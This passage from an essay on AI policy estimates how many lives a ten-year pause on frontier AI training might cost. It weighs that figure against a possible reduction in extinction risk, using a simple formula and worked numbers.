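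The medical argument needs an estimate of how many lives a pause would cost. Let d be the number of deaths a year that frontier training would have prevented, s the share of those that existing and capped models could prevent anyway, T the length of the pause in years and P the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a pause saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

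d × (1 − s) × T / P

About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of roughly 8 billion. Suppose frontier training would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, or 15 million a year, from the first day of a ten-year pause. If existing and capped models could prevent none of those 15 million, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.9 percentage points to offset the deaths. If they could prevent half, a reduction of about 0.9 points would be enough.

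Scher and colleagues take a 10% chance of extinction seriously, so on their view a pause would be worthwhile even if it removed only a fifth of the risk. Someone who thinks careful developers can keep the total risk below half a percentage point would reject the pause in both cases. The assumed number of deaths is probably too high for the early years, because new treatments must go through laboratory work and clinical trials however good the AI is. A pause could also fail to reduce the risk, for example if a secret project continued or if researchers made little progress on safety during it.
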